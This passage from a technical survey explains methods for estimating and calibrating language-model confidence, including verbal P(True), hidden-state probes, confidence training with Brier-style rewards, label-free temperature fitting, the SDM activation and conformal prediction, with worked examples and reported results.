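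$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}})}}$$

The method needs no labels in this form, but it depends on how well the model learned to check answers in training. Phalod found that this ability varies greatly. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.886 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 0.753 for the total probability of the chosen answer. With a 10% error rate allowed, the system could answer 46% of the questions using P(True), compared with 33% using answer probability.

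On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, answer probability instead did better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.742 against 0.667. The much smaller TinyLlama had an AUROC of 0.363 for P(True), meaning its wrong answers tended to get higher scores than its right ones. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, rewording the request raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. Phalod's tests covered only multiple-choice questions and models with at most 8 billion parameters. They still show that developers need labelled answers to find out whether P(True) works for their model and task.

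Labels can also improve the method. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, asked models to judge answers with "Yes" or "No" and computed confidence by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of both words. They then fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on examples that included these judgments. On trivia questions, the ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.050 and the AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908. Across seven tasks, some of which used the probabilities of answer labels instead, the average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. The training data covered all seven tasks, so these results don't show how well the method works on a new task.

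Better calibration made the score easier to use. In one test, a system looked up documents only when the score was below a threshold. Before fine-tuning, most scores were near 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%. With a threshold of 0.7, the system looked up documents for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from looking them up for every question.

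Xie and colleagues argue that supervised training preserves calibration because it teaches a model to match frequencies in the data, whereas reinforcement learning shifts probability towards whatever earns reward. Their experiment supports this only in part. Further reinforcement learning on the same data slightly improved the average ECE, to 0.135, and barely changed the AUROC. Training on pairs of better and worse answers improved the ECE to 0.117 but lowered the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.785. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show how much that earlier stage harmed calibration.

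### Probes on hidden states

A probe can use information that doesn't appear in the output probabilities. To build one, a developer records a hidden state h for each question, marks the model's answer right or wrong, and fits a weight for each number in the hidden state. A common choice is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

A probe leaves the model unchanged and adds very little computation. When labels are scarce, simple probes seem to work best. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), which used 600 training examples per subject area, logistic regression was better calibrated than probes with extra layers, which overfitted.

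Probes may answer the objection that learned scores ignore unfamiliarity. In the earlier example of questions with logits of 4 and 0, if one number in the hidden state were 0 for familiar questions and 1 for unfamiliar ones, logistic regression would give that number a weight of about −2.5. The confidence would then be 0.95 for familiar questions and 0.60 for unfamiliar ones, matching the observed accuracy. But this works only if the labelled examples include unfamiliar questions. If the number is always 0 in those examples, its weight has no effect on the fit, and the usual penalty on large weights sets it to zero. The probe then gives unfamiliar questions a confidence of 0.95 too.

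Some probes predict errors before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe that predicts whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and the researchers had removed its linear effect from the hidden states before fitting the probe.

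A high AUROC doesn't show that the hidden state adds much information, because other signals may predict the same errors. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured what hidden states added to signals from the output. On multiple-choice questions, they raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a test about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. That test left little room for improvement, since the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen.

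*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a similarly small gain. Its probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best prediction from features of the prompt, such as the question's category, but this gain was smaller than the variation between test runs. Its probes detected refusal more easily than correctness. The paper suggests this is because the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its hidden states must encode refusal, whereas correctness depends on the outside world and the model need not represent it.

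Hidden states may be more useful early in an answer, when there is little text to judge. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe used hidden states from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, before the model had stated an answer. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the size of this advantage is uncertain, and the probe did not beat a fine-tuned language model given the same text. These comparisons suggest that people using closed models, who cannot read hidden states, can often recover much of what a probe detects from other signals.

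### The internal accuracy signal and stated confidence

The easiest confidence score for a user to obtain is the one the model states, such as "I am 90% sure". In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) investigated why this number is often only weakly related to accuracy. They had three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times, then trained probes to predict the fraction of correct answers from the hidden state at the end of the question. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated with observed accuracy at 0.80. They trained other probes to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a confidence rating.

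Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the directions for accuracy and stated confidence were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains a good estimate of its accuracy but does not use it when stating confidence.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so these two directions are about as unrelated as random ones. Miao and Ungar confirmed this by comparing sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, close to the 79 degrees expected at random.

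The relationship also depends on the prompt and on how the researchers define the directions. When they instead used the difference between average hidden states for high and low values, the cosine reached +0.26 if the model only rated its confidence, but −0.63 if it also solved the problem in the same response. The accuracy probe may partly detect how hard a question is, which simple features of the prompt can also reveal.

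Miao and Ungar used the internal signal to correct the stated number by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state while the model generates text. The method has three steps:

1. A probe predicts the model's accuracy on the question, and a further fit to labelled answers calibrates that prediction.
2. Tests on other questions show how much steering is needed, on average, to produce each level of stated confidence.
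3. The model rates its confidence in a separate run, with enough steering to bring the rating close to the probe's prediction.

On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures use the average of 50 confidence ratings per question, so a single rating could be less reliable. The probe's prediction is already a confidence score, and steering adds no information about whether the answer is right, so a developer who can read hidden states could show users that score directly.

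### Training a model to state its confidence

Training can build accurate confidence into the model's own responses. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score for this purpose. The model answers a question and then gives its confidence as a whole number from 0 to N, where N is usually 100. If r_k is the probability that it states the number k, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

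$$L = \sum_{k=0}^{N} r_k\,(k/N - y)^2$$

The expected penalty is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might state. It is lowest when the model always states the number closest to its true chance of being correct. Suppose that chance is 0.7 and the model can state only 0%, 50% or 100%. The expected penalties are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.30. Choosing randomly among the options can't bring the average below 0.25, so the best policy is always to state 50%. Training requires only a right or wrong label for each answer, so nobody has to supply a "correct" confidence.

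Li and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. This took about four minutes on four GPUs. For Llama, the average ECE across five datasets fell from 0.277 to 0.108, and the AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.674. Much of the improvement was on HotpotQA. On the other four datasets, the average ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.125, with hardly any change on StrategyQA, where questions require unstated reasoning steps. Qwen's average ECE across all five datasets fell less, from 0.378 to 0.287.

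Li and colleagues also used the trained Llama model to rate answers from GPT-4o, which they could not retrain. The average ECE of these ratings was 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. But the AUROC rose only from 0.595 to 0.628, so the ratings were still weak at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

Models that write out long chains of reasoning usually learn to do so through reinforcement learning, in which they generate answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers can include confidence in the reward. One method, RLCR, gives an answer with correctness z and stated confidence c a reward of

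$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.99, while a wrong answer with the same confidence gets −0.81. If the chance of being correct is p and the stated confidence is c, the expected reward is p² − (c − p)². This is highest when c = p, where it equals p². That maximum increases with accuracy, so the model can't gain by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

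In practice, the model learns only from the confidence values it states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that before this training, three models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many answers were wrong. Training adjusts each value in proportion to how often the model states it, so rare values become common slowly. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

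Their solution, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised training first. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response's target confidence is the average of the share of the 50 that were right and the response's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 40 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.9 for each right response and 0.4 for each wrong one. The targets are therefore higher for right responses but still average 0.8, the model's accuracy on the question. The training data contain equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the model learns to state low confidence as well as high. To avoid teaching it bad reasoning, the researchers train it to imitate the reasoning only in the right responses.

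The training used mathematics problems. These are the average results for Qwen3-8B on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general questions:

| Added training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR alone | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
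| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Using both stages gave the best results on every measure, with slightly higher accuracy than RLCR alone. CalibSFT also improved average calibration and discrimination with four other confidence rewards. But CalibSFT alone made discrimination worse on general questions. Even after both stages, ECE on those questions was about twice as high as on mathematics.

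### Calibration without labels

Grading answers can require expensive experts, as in medicine, so Luo, Wang and colleagues proposed a way to fit a temperature without labels. Their method uses the pretrained model, whose probabilities are often better calibrated than those of the post-trained version that people use. Both models answer the same unlabelled questions, and the method chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's.

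Adjusting a post-trained model's temperature to match the pretrained model's confidence works poorly when the two models prefer different answers. Suppose the post-trained model chooses A on a two-option question, but the pretrained model gives A a probability of only 0.4. Raising the temperature moves the post-trained model's probability for A towards 0.5 but never below it, so fitting this question alone would raise the temperature without limit. The pretrained model's probabilities also reflect its own accuracy, which is usually lower than the post-trained model's. The method, called DACA, therefore uses only questions on which the two models agree.

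On MMLU, DACA reduced Gemma-3-12B-Instruct's ECE from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly lower than the 0.097 from temperature scaling with a small labelled set. The pretrained model and the model being calibrated can come from different developers. Using any one of three small open models to calibrate GPT-4o on medical exam questions reduced its ECE from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080.

Discarding questions on which the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model disagree can waste a lot of data. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the two versions of a typical model disagreed on 29% of medical questions and 47% of mathematics questions. Its method keeps these questions but gives them less weight. If the pretrained model assigns a probability of 0.5 to its own answer and 0.4 to the post-trained model's answer, its support for the post-trained model's answer is 0.4/0.5, or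 0.8. The method multiplies this by the average support from other pretrained models. If that average is 0.5, the question gets a weight of 0.4, compared with 1 for a question on which the two versions agree. The average ECE fell from 0.067 with DACA to 0.051 with SupportCal on the medical questions, and from 0.078 to 0.057 on the mathematics questions.

Both methods assume that the pretrained model is well calibrated on the task, but that won't always be true. Tao and colleagues found that post-training improved calibration in Qwen3, although DACA still halved the ECE of one Qwen3 model on MMLU. A developer needs at least some labelled answers to check the assumption on a new task.

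## Methods that combine the two signals

Some researchers argue that a confidence score should use both closeness to the training data and evidence from the model's past answers, because the two measure different things. A model's output probability measures how likely it is to give one answer rather than the alternatives, so it is often low when a question is ambiguous. Distance to a reference set indicates how much similar material the set contains.

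A familiar but ambiguous question can be close to the training data and still get a low probability, so distance alone would miss the uncertainty. Probability alone would miss the opposite case, where the model is overconfident about an unfamiliar question that is far from the training data.

A flexible learned score could detect unfamiliar questions by itself, for example from hidden states, but only if its labelled examples include such questions, as the earlier probe example showed. This requirement matters for combined methods because some learn from labelled answers how much distance should lower confidence, while others fix the effect in advance.

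### Combining ranks

Distances and probabilities have different scales, so adding them directly makes little sense. Hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ) converts both to ranks before combining them. *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (2025) describes HUQ as combining a density-based score with the probability of the model's top answer.

Let U_A be the uncertainty from the probability and U_E the uncertainty from the distance. R(u, D) is the position of u when the uncertainties in a dataset D run from lowest to highest. One cut-off on distance separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and a cut-off on probability separates clear inputs from ambiguous ones. The HUQ score is

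$$U(x) = \begin{cases} R(U_A(x), D_{\text{fam}}) & \text{if } x \text{ is familiar and clear} \\ R(U_A(x), D) & \text{if } x \text{ is familiar but ambiguous} \\ (1-\alpha)\,R(U_E(x), D) + \alpha\,R(U_A(x), D) & \text{if } x \text{ is unfamiliar} \end{cases}$$

Here D_fam contains only the familiar examples, and α sets the weight of probability. Distance determines which group an input belongs to but does not otherwise affect the ranking of familiar inputs.

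Suppose D has 100 examples, of which 60 are familiar, and α is 0.5. A clear familiar question that ranks 20th among the familiar examples scores 20. An ambiguous familiar question that ranks 90th by probability scores 90. An unfamiliar question that ranks 95th by distance and 75th by probability scores 85. The system would therefore decline the ambiguous familiar question before the unfamiliar one, although the unfamiliar one is doubtful by both distance and probability.

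The medical study considers this a flaw and proposes a modified score, HUQ-2:

$$U(x) = (1-\alpha)\,R(U_E(x), D)^2\,l_1(U_A(x)) + \alpha\,R(U_A(x), D)^2\,l_2(U_E(x))$$

The functions l₁ and l₂ make each signal's weight depend on the other signal, so the score no longer needs a separate formula for each group. Squaring the ranks gives extra weight to inputs that are extreme on either measure.

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested a similarly structured hybrid on generated text, and its good results are some evidence for the design. But a rank only shows which answers to doubt first. A HUQ score of 85 does not correspond to any particular chance of error, so the user needs labelled answers to convert it into a probability, and also to choose α and the cut-offs.

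### Correcting confidence on isolated inputs

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues introduced proximity-informed calibration, which produces a probability. They studied mainly image classifiers and found that models tended to be more overconfident on inputs with few close neighbours, even after temperature scaling. Their method measures proximity from the average distance to an input's nearest neighbours, then uses labelled examples to learn how accuracy depends on both proximity and the original confidence.

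The simpler version groups labelled answers by confidence and proximity, then moves the scores in each group towards the group's observed accuracy. In the earlier example, the questions had identical logits, so a single temperature gave them all a confidence of 0.775. Grouping by proximity as well could give the familiar questions 0.95 and the unfamiliar ones 0.60.

A second version avoids groups by estimating how common each combination of confidence s and proximity D is among right and wrong answers. Bayes' rule then gives

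$$P(\text{correct} \mid s, D) = \frac{p(s, D \mid \text{correct})\,P(\text{correct})}{p(s, D \mid \text{correct})\,P(\text{correct}) + p(s, D \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and the combination of 0.9 confidence and low proximity is three times as common among its wrong answers as among its right ones. The corrected confidence for an answer with that combination is 0.8/(0.8 + 3 × 0.2), or about 0.57.

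Both versions need enough labelled answers to isolated inputs, which are by definition scarce. If an input is further from its neighbours than any labelled example is, the data provide no direct estimate of how much to lower confidence in the answer.

### The similarity-distance-magnitude activation

In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, Schmaltz (2025) proposed the similarity-distance-magnitude (SDM) activation as a replacement for softmax, the standard function that converts logits into probabilities. A fixed formula determines how distance affects confidence, so confidence falls to chance for inputs beyond the range of the labelled data.

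The method applies to classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The language model's weights stay fixed. A small network, the adaptor, compresses the model's hidden states into 1,000 numbers and computes new logits z′ from them. These replace the model's own logits, so SDM rates the adaptor's answers, which may differ from the language model's.

Similarity, q, is the number of nearby training examples that the adaptor classified correctly and with the same label it predicts for the new input. The count starts with the nearest example and stops at the first one that doesn't meet both conditions. Suppose the adaptor predicts "positive" for a new review. If it correctly classified the two nearest training reviews as positive but the third is negative, q is 2. If the nearest example fails either condition, q is 0.

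Distance, d, is a number from 0 to 1 that is higher for closer inputs. The method finds how far the new input is from its nearest training example. For each true label, it then computes the share of calibration examples that were further from their own nearest training example. The lowest share is d. If 40% of negative calibration reviews and 25% of positive ones were further away, d is 0.25. If the new input is further away than every calibration example, d is 0. The comparison excludes calibration examples with q = 0, which Schmaltz treats as effectively outside the distribution.

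Magnitude is the logit itself. The SDM activation combines the three by raising a base b = 2 + q to the power of d times each logit, then dividing by the total over all labels:

$$\text{SDM}(z')_i = \frac{b^{\,d z'_i}}{\sum_j b^{\,d z'_j}}$$

Ordinary softmax is the special case with d = 1 and q = e − 2, or about 0.72. More generally, the formula is equivalent to softmax with a separate temperature for each input:

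$$\tau = \frac{1}{d \,\ln(2+q)}$$

With logits of 2 and 0, the first label gets these confidences:

| Similarity q | Distance d | Equivalent temperature | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | Ordinary softmax | 1 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| 98 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.9999 |
| 98 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.909 |
| Any | 0 | Infinite | 0.5 |

Unlike temperature scaling, SDM can give inputs with these logits different confidences, from 0.5 to almost 1. The preferred label stays the same unless d is 0, when the labels tie.

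Schmaltz also trains the adaptor with this formula. The first pass through the training data uses ordinary softmax, and the method recalculates q and d after every pass. In the experiments, Schmaltz repeated the process with ten random splits of the data and kept the adaptor with the lowest loss on its calibration set.

The matching lets a user look up the training examples behind a score and add newly labelled examples without retraining the adaptor. These additions can change q and d, and therefore the confidence, but not the predicted label. However, the system has to store the training vectors and search them for every new input. Schmaltz compares this overhead to that of the document search that many language model systems already perform.

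### Searching for a high-reliability region

The formula alone can still give too high a confidence. With q = 0, d = 0.5 and logits of 10 and 0, the confidence is 2⁵/(2⁵ + 1), or 0.97, although the nearest training example does not support the prediction. Schmaltz (2025) acknowledges in *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* that a large logit on unusual data can have this effect. The full method, the SDM estimator, therefore accepts an answer only if it also falls in a "high-reliability region".

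To find the region, the method first adjusts q for the confidence in the predicted label ŷ:

$$q' = \min\left(q,\,(2+q)^{\text{SDM}(z')_{\hat{y}}}\right)$$

For the three rows of the table with q = 98 or with d = 0 and the same q, q′ is 98, about 66 and 10. The search then uses the calibration set and a target accuracy α, such as 0.95:

1. Sort the calibration examples by q′, leaving out those at 0.
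2. Take the lowest value as the cut-off and keep every example at or above it.
3. For each true label c, find the threshold ψ_c that a fraction α of the kept examples reach with their score for that label.
4. If every threshold is at least α, stop. Otherwise, raise the cut-off to the next value and repeat from step 3.

The system accepts a new answer if its q′ reaches the cut-off and its confidence reaches the threshold for the predicted label. For Phi-3.5, a small language model from Microsoft, the cut-off on film reviews was 52.2. An input with a q′ of 66 and a confidence of 0.909 would pass the cut-off but fail on confidence, because no threshold can be below 0.95. If the search runs out of examples, there is no region at that target, which is a sign to the developer that the model is too weak or there is too little data.

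A short argument explains what the thresholds can assure. Consider inputs in the region whose true label is c, and let a be the fraction whose score for c reaches ψ_c. If new inputs behave like the calibration examples, a is at least 0.95. Scores across labels add up to 1 and every threshold is above one half, so only one label can pass. At most 1 − a of the inputs can therefore pass with a wrong label, and the accuracy among accepted inputs is at least

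$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)} = a \ge 0.95$$

This is a form of conformal prediction applied to each label within the region. In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification* (2025), Schmaltz states the result only on average, for new inputs drawn independently from the same distribution as the calibration examples. In the published version of *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2026), Schmaltz sets the minimum threshold at 1/C for C labels, which is one half for two labels.

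The method does not fully meet the conditions for a strict guarantee. The calibration examples help select the adaptor, determine d, choose the cut-off and set the thresholds. The search also stops at the first cut-off that looks good enough, which may look good only by chance. Checking the accuracy of the chosen region would require a fresh set of labelled examples. Schmaltz describes the search as estimating a region that approximately satisfies the assumptions.

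The assurance also concerns accuracy among items that share a true label, which can differ greatly from accuracy among items that share a predicted label. Suppose a system correctly labels 95% of both true and false statements, but only 100 of 10,000 statements are true. It labels 95 true statements and 495 false ones as true, so only 16% of its "true" verdicts are right. Schmaltz measures both kinds of accuracy, but supports the second with experiments rather than with the argument behind the assurance.

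A distribution shift should do no harm if it puts more inputs far from the training data while those inside the region behave as before, because the system will reject more inputs. But if the relationship between inputs and labels changes inside the region, the change cannot be detected from the distances. Schmaltz accepts that no method can stay calibrated under every possible shift.

Small calibration sets add further uncertainty, since d is itself an estimate. Schmaltz recommends that applications reduce d by a margin that depends on the number n of comparable calibration examples:

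$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2}{1-\alpha}}$$

With α = 0.95, the margin is about 0.04 for 1,000 comparable examples and 0.14 for 100. In the table row with q = 98 and d = 0.25, this lowers the confidence from 0.909 to 0.87 with 1,000 examples, or to 0.74 with 100. The main experiments used the simpler version without this margin.

### Experiments on reviews and factual statements

Schmaltz tested SDM on two tasks with a target accuracy of 95%. For the first, the adaptor learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 18,000 reviews for training and calibration. One test set had 1,583 further reviews, and another had 4,750 social media posts, which differ from the reviews in topic, style and length. The second task was to judge whether statements were true. The 6,000 statements for training and calibration came from templates and a knowledge base. A language model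 wrote the 245 test statements, and people checked them.

The comparisons included temperature scaling on Phi-3.5's own answers, temperature scaling on an adaptor trained with ordinary softmax, and a Bayesian output layer, which represents uncertainty about its own weights. Each cell below gives the accuracy among accepted answers, followed by the approximate share of answers accepted:

| Method, with Phi-3.5 | Film reviews | Social media posts | Factual statements |
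|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, own answers | 95%, 90% | 84%, 79% | 88%, 76% |
| Temperature scaling, adaptor | 99%, 83% | 87%, 7% | 88%, 36% |
| Bayesian output layer | 99%, 82% | 94%, 7% | 88%, 38% |
| SDM estimator | 99%, 68% | 100%, 1% or less | 100%, 12% |

These results support the main claim for SDM. Someone who relied on temperature scaling for Phi-3.5's own answers would have expected an error rate of at most 5% on the social media posts, but the actual rate was 16%. Every answer SDM accepted on the two shifted test sets was correct.

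But SDM accepted only about 50 of the posts (1%) and about 29 of the statements (12%). Even if all 29 statements are right, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, twice the target. The adaptor judged all the accepted statements true, so the test provides no evidence about its "false" verdicts. As Schmaltz notes, a method that rejects everything would also meet the accuracy criterion.

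SDM also rejected more familiar data than necessary. Its adaptor classified 96% of the film reviews correctly with no rejections, which already met the target, yet SDM rejected about a third of the reviews.

Removing parts of the method shows what each contributes. When Schmaltz used distance without similarity, the system accepted only 54% of the film reviews. Adding similarity and accepting every answer with an SDM confidence of at least 0.95 raised this to 81%, close to the scaled adaptor's 83%. The same threshold also worked on the social media posts, where it accepted about 2% with 99% accuracy. So for Phi-3.5 on sentiment, most of the protection came from the activation, and the search for a region mainly increased rejections.

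The search was more useful with Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model (47 billion parameters). It found no region for the factual statements at a 95% target, so the system rejected all of them. The simple threshold would have accepted a little over a quarter of them with 93% accuracy, below the target. When Schmaltz lowered the target to 94%, SDM accepted 19% of the statements. Of those answers, 96% were correct, but only 80% of the few "false" verdicts among them were correct.

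The Bayesian layer was competitive with SDM on sentiment. With Mixtral, it accepted about 12% of the social media posts with 96% accuracy, while SDM accepted about 2% with 95%. However, only 79% of the Bayesian layer's "negative" verdicts were right, compared with almost 95% of SDM's. Which method is better depends on whether the user needs high accuracy overall or for each type of verdict.

Another test suggests that SDM can reject unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well. Schmaltz shuffled the words of the film reviews, which made them look very strange but kept words such as "wonderful" and "boring". With Phi-3.5, the scaled adaptor accepted about 21% of the shuffled reviews and was right on 97% of those it accepted, while SDM accepted fewer than 1%. But on the same reviews, temperature scaling of Phi-3.5's own answers gave an accuracy of only 75%, so rejecting them would have helped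 a user of that method.

The comparison uses a single threshold, so it doesn't show whether SDM ranks answers better or is just stricter. A higher threshold for the Bayesian layer would also reduce the number of accepted posts and might raise their accuracy. Testing the methods at equal acceptance rates would help settle the question. But users usually have to set a threshold before they see shifted data, and the experiments reflect that.

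### Later work on language models

These experiments used language models as classifiers. In later work, Schmaltz applied SDM to generated text by using it to classify each output as right or wrong. Two language models, Phi-3.5 and Gemma-4-E2B (a small model from Google), had to put the last three words of a sentence in the correct order. The target accuracy was 99%.

Schmaltz fine-tuned some models only on correct sentences and others on both correct and incorrect sentences, with labels. The models trained on both ordered 90% to 94% of ordinary Wikipedia sentences correctly, but SDM accepted only 4% to 9% of their outputs. Its classifications of those accepted outputs were 99% to 100% accurate. On 60-word sentences, SDM accepted at most 0.24% of outputs, although the models still ordered 87% to 91% of the sentences correctly. For the models fine-tuned only on correct sentences, just 2 of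 24 SDM estimators found a region.

A high acceptance rate did not necessarily mean the model was useful. Before fine-tuning, Gemma got only 0.2% of the Wikipedia sentences right, yet SDM accepted 63% of its outputs for a verdict because it could classify them as wrong with high confidence. Schmaltz calls the study small-scale and suggests that developers who want fewer rejections first try collecting more training and calibration data for the estimator.

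Developers can also reduce the waste by repeating the search at lower targets on the remaining examples. This gives a series of regions with targets such as 95%, 90% and 85%, so an answer outside the strictest region still gets a graded score.

SDM normally needs hidden states, which the developers of closed models rarely share. *Introspectable, Updatable, and Uncertainty-aware Classification of Language Model Instruction-following* (Schmaltz, 2026) works around this by combining the outputs of several closed models with the hidden states of an open one. Schmaltz describes this version as more reliable than a model's stated confidence, but less robust than one that could use the closed models' own hidden states. The open-source release includes more than two million examples for training such estimators.

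All these SDM experiments come from Schmaltz, whose company, Reexpress AI, distributes the method. The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the tests. Larger shifted test sets would be especially useful, because SDM accepts so few answers on shifted inputs that even a perfect record on a few hundred of these inputs is weak evidence of its true error rate.

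## What each kind of score can guarantee

Schmaltz's assurance for SDM holds only on average, and only if new inputs behave like the calibration examples. Other guarantees about confidence are similarly limited. A developer can prove an upper bound on false alarms with a distance threshold, or, with a learned score, an upper bound on calibration error or on how often a set of candidate answers misses the right one, averaged over many questions. To prove anything about a single new answer with either kind of score, the developer has to assume something about how accuracy varies from one question to the next.

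### Sampling error in learned scores

Developers never observe the true accuracy behind a confidence score, only the share of right answers in a sample. Suppose a calibration set has 100 answers with scores between 0.75 and 0.85, and 80 of them are right. If these answers are independent draws from the same source as later ones, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, gives a 95% interval for the accuracy in that band:

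$$\hat{a} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

Here â is the observed accuracy and n is the number of answers. With 100 answers the margin is about 0.14, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.94. An exact binomial interval needs the same assumptions and is narrower, about 0.71 to 0.87. Halving the Hoeffding margin takes four times as many answers, and 1,000 answers in the band would reduce the margin to 0.04.

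A developer with 1,000 graded answers therefore has to compromise between having more bands and having smaller margins. Ten bands of 100 answers give a margin of 0.14 each, or 0.17 if all ten intervals have to hold at once. Two bands of 500 give a margin of 0.06 each but separate the answers less finely. The developer should also choose the edges of the bands on separate data.

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, showed that such intervals are closely tied to calibration. If a developer replaces every score in a band with the midpoint of that band's interval, the new scores are calibrated to within the margin, with the same probability. This guarantee is "distribution-free", meaning it holds however the questions and errors are distributed. Gupta and colleagues also proved that temperature scaling and Platt scaling cannot have this guarantee,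 even with unlimited calibration data.

The reason is that these methods can produce a continuous range of scores, and an exact value such as 0.7312 may occur only once, or never, in the calibration set. To interpret such a value, the methods assume that accuracy follows a curve of a particular shape. If accuracy doesn't follow that shape, more data will improve the fit but won't remove the mismatch. Temperature scaling can still work well, as it did in the tests by Luo and colleagues, but developers have to measure whether it does each time.

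Calibration describes groups of answers, so two calibrated scores can disagree about the same question. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for the same day, such as 60% and 30%. Both figures can be right because each is an average over a different set of days.

### Conformal prediction

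Conformal prediction offers a different guarantee. Instead of attaching a number to one answer, it produces a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, which statisticians call the coverage. The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses calibration examples that played no part in training the model. For a multiple-choice exam with 99 calibration questions and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

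1. For each calibration question, compute 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the right option. This error score is high when the model did badly.
2. Sort the 99 error scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, compute the same score for every option and keep the options at or below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15.

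*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) gives the simple argument behind the guarantee. Add the error score of the new question's right option to the 99 calibration scores. If all 100 questions are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case it is at or below the threshold, and the right option is in the set. Ties can only raise the coverage. With n calibration examples and an allowed error rate of α, the threshold is the score with rank

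$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

The argument makes no assumption about the model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that it holds even for a very poor model and a small calibration set. A poor model produces large prediction sets.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over questions. A developer has only one calibration set, which may be unusually easy. For independent examples without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage from a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution. With 99 examples, the distribution has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03, and the chance that coverage is below 85% is about 6%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation is 0.01. A developer who wants more certainty can raise the threshold. Using the 95th smallest of the 99 scores instead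 of the 90th increases the chance of at least 90% coverage from about 54% to about 97%, but makes the prediction sets larger.

The size of the set can serve as a rough confidence score, since a single option suggests that the model is sure. But the 90% guarantee applies to all the sets together, and Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that coverage can be far lower among cases that someone selects. If a selective prediction system answers only when the set has a single option, and this happens for half of the questions, up to 20% of its answers could be wrong without violating the guarantee.

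### Why no method can guarantee every answer

An average can also hide failures on unfamiliar questions. Suppose 90% of questions are familiar and 10% are not. If the sets contain the right answer for 97% of the familiar questions and 27% of the unfamiliar ones, the overall coverage is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27%, or 90%. The method meets its 90% guarantee but is nearly useless for unfamiliar questions.

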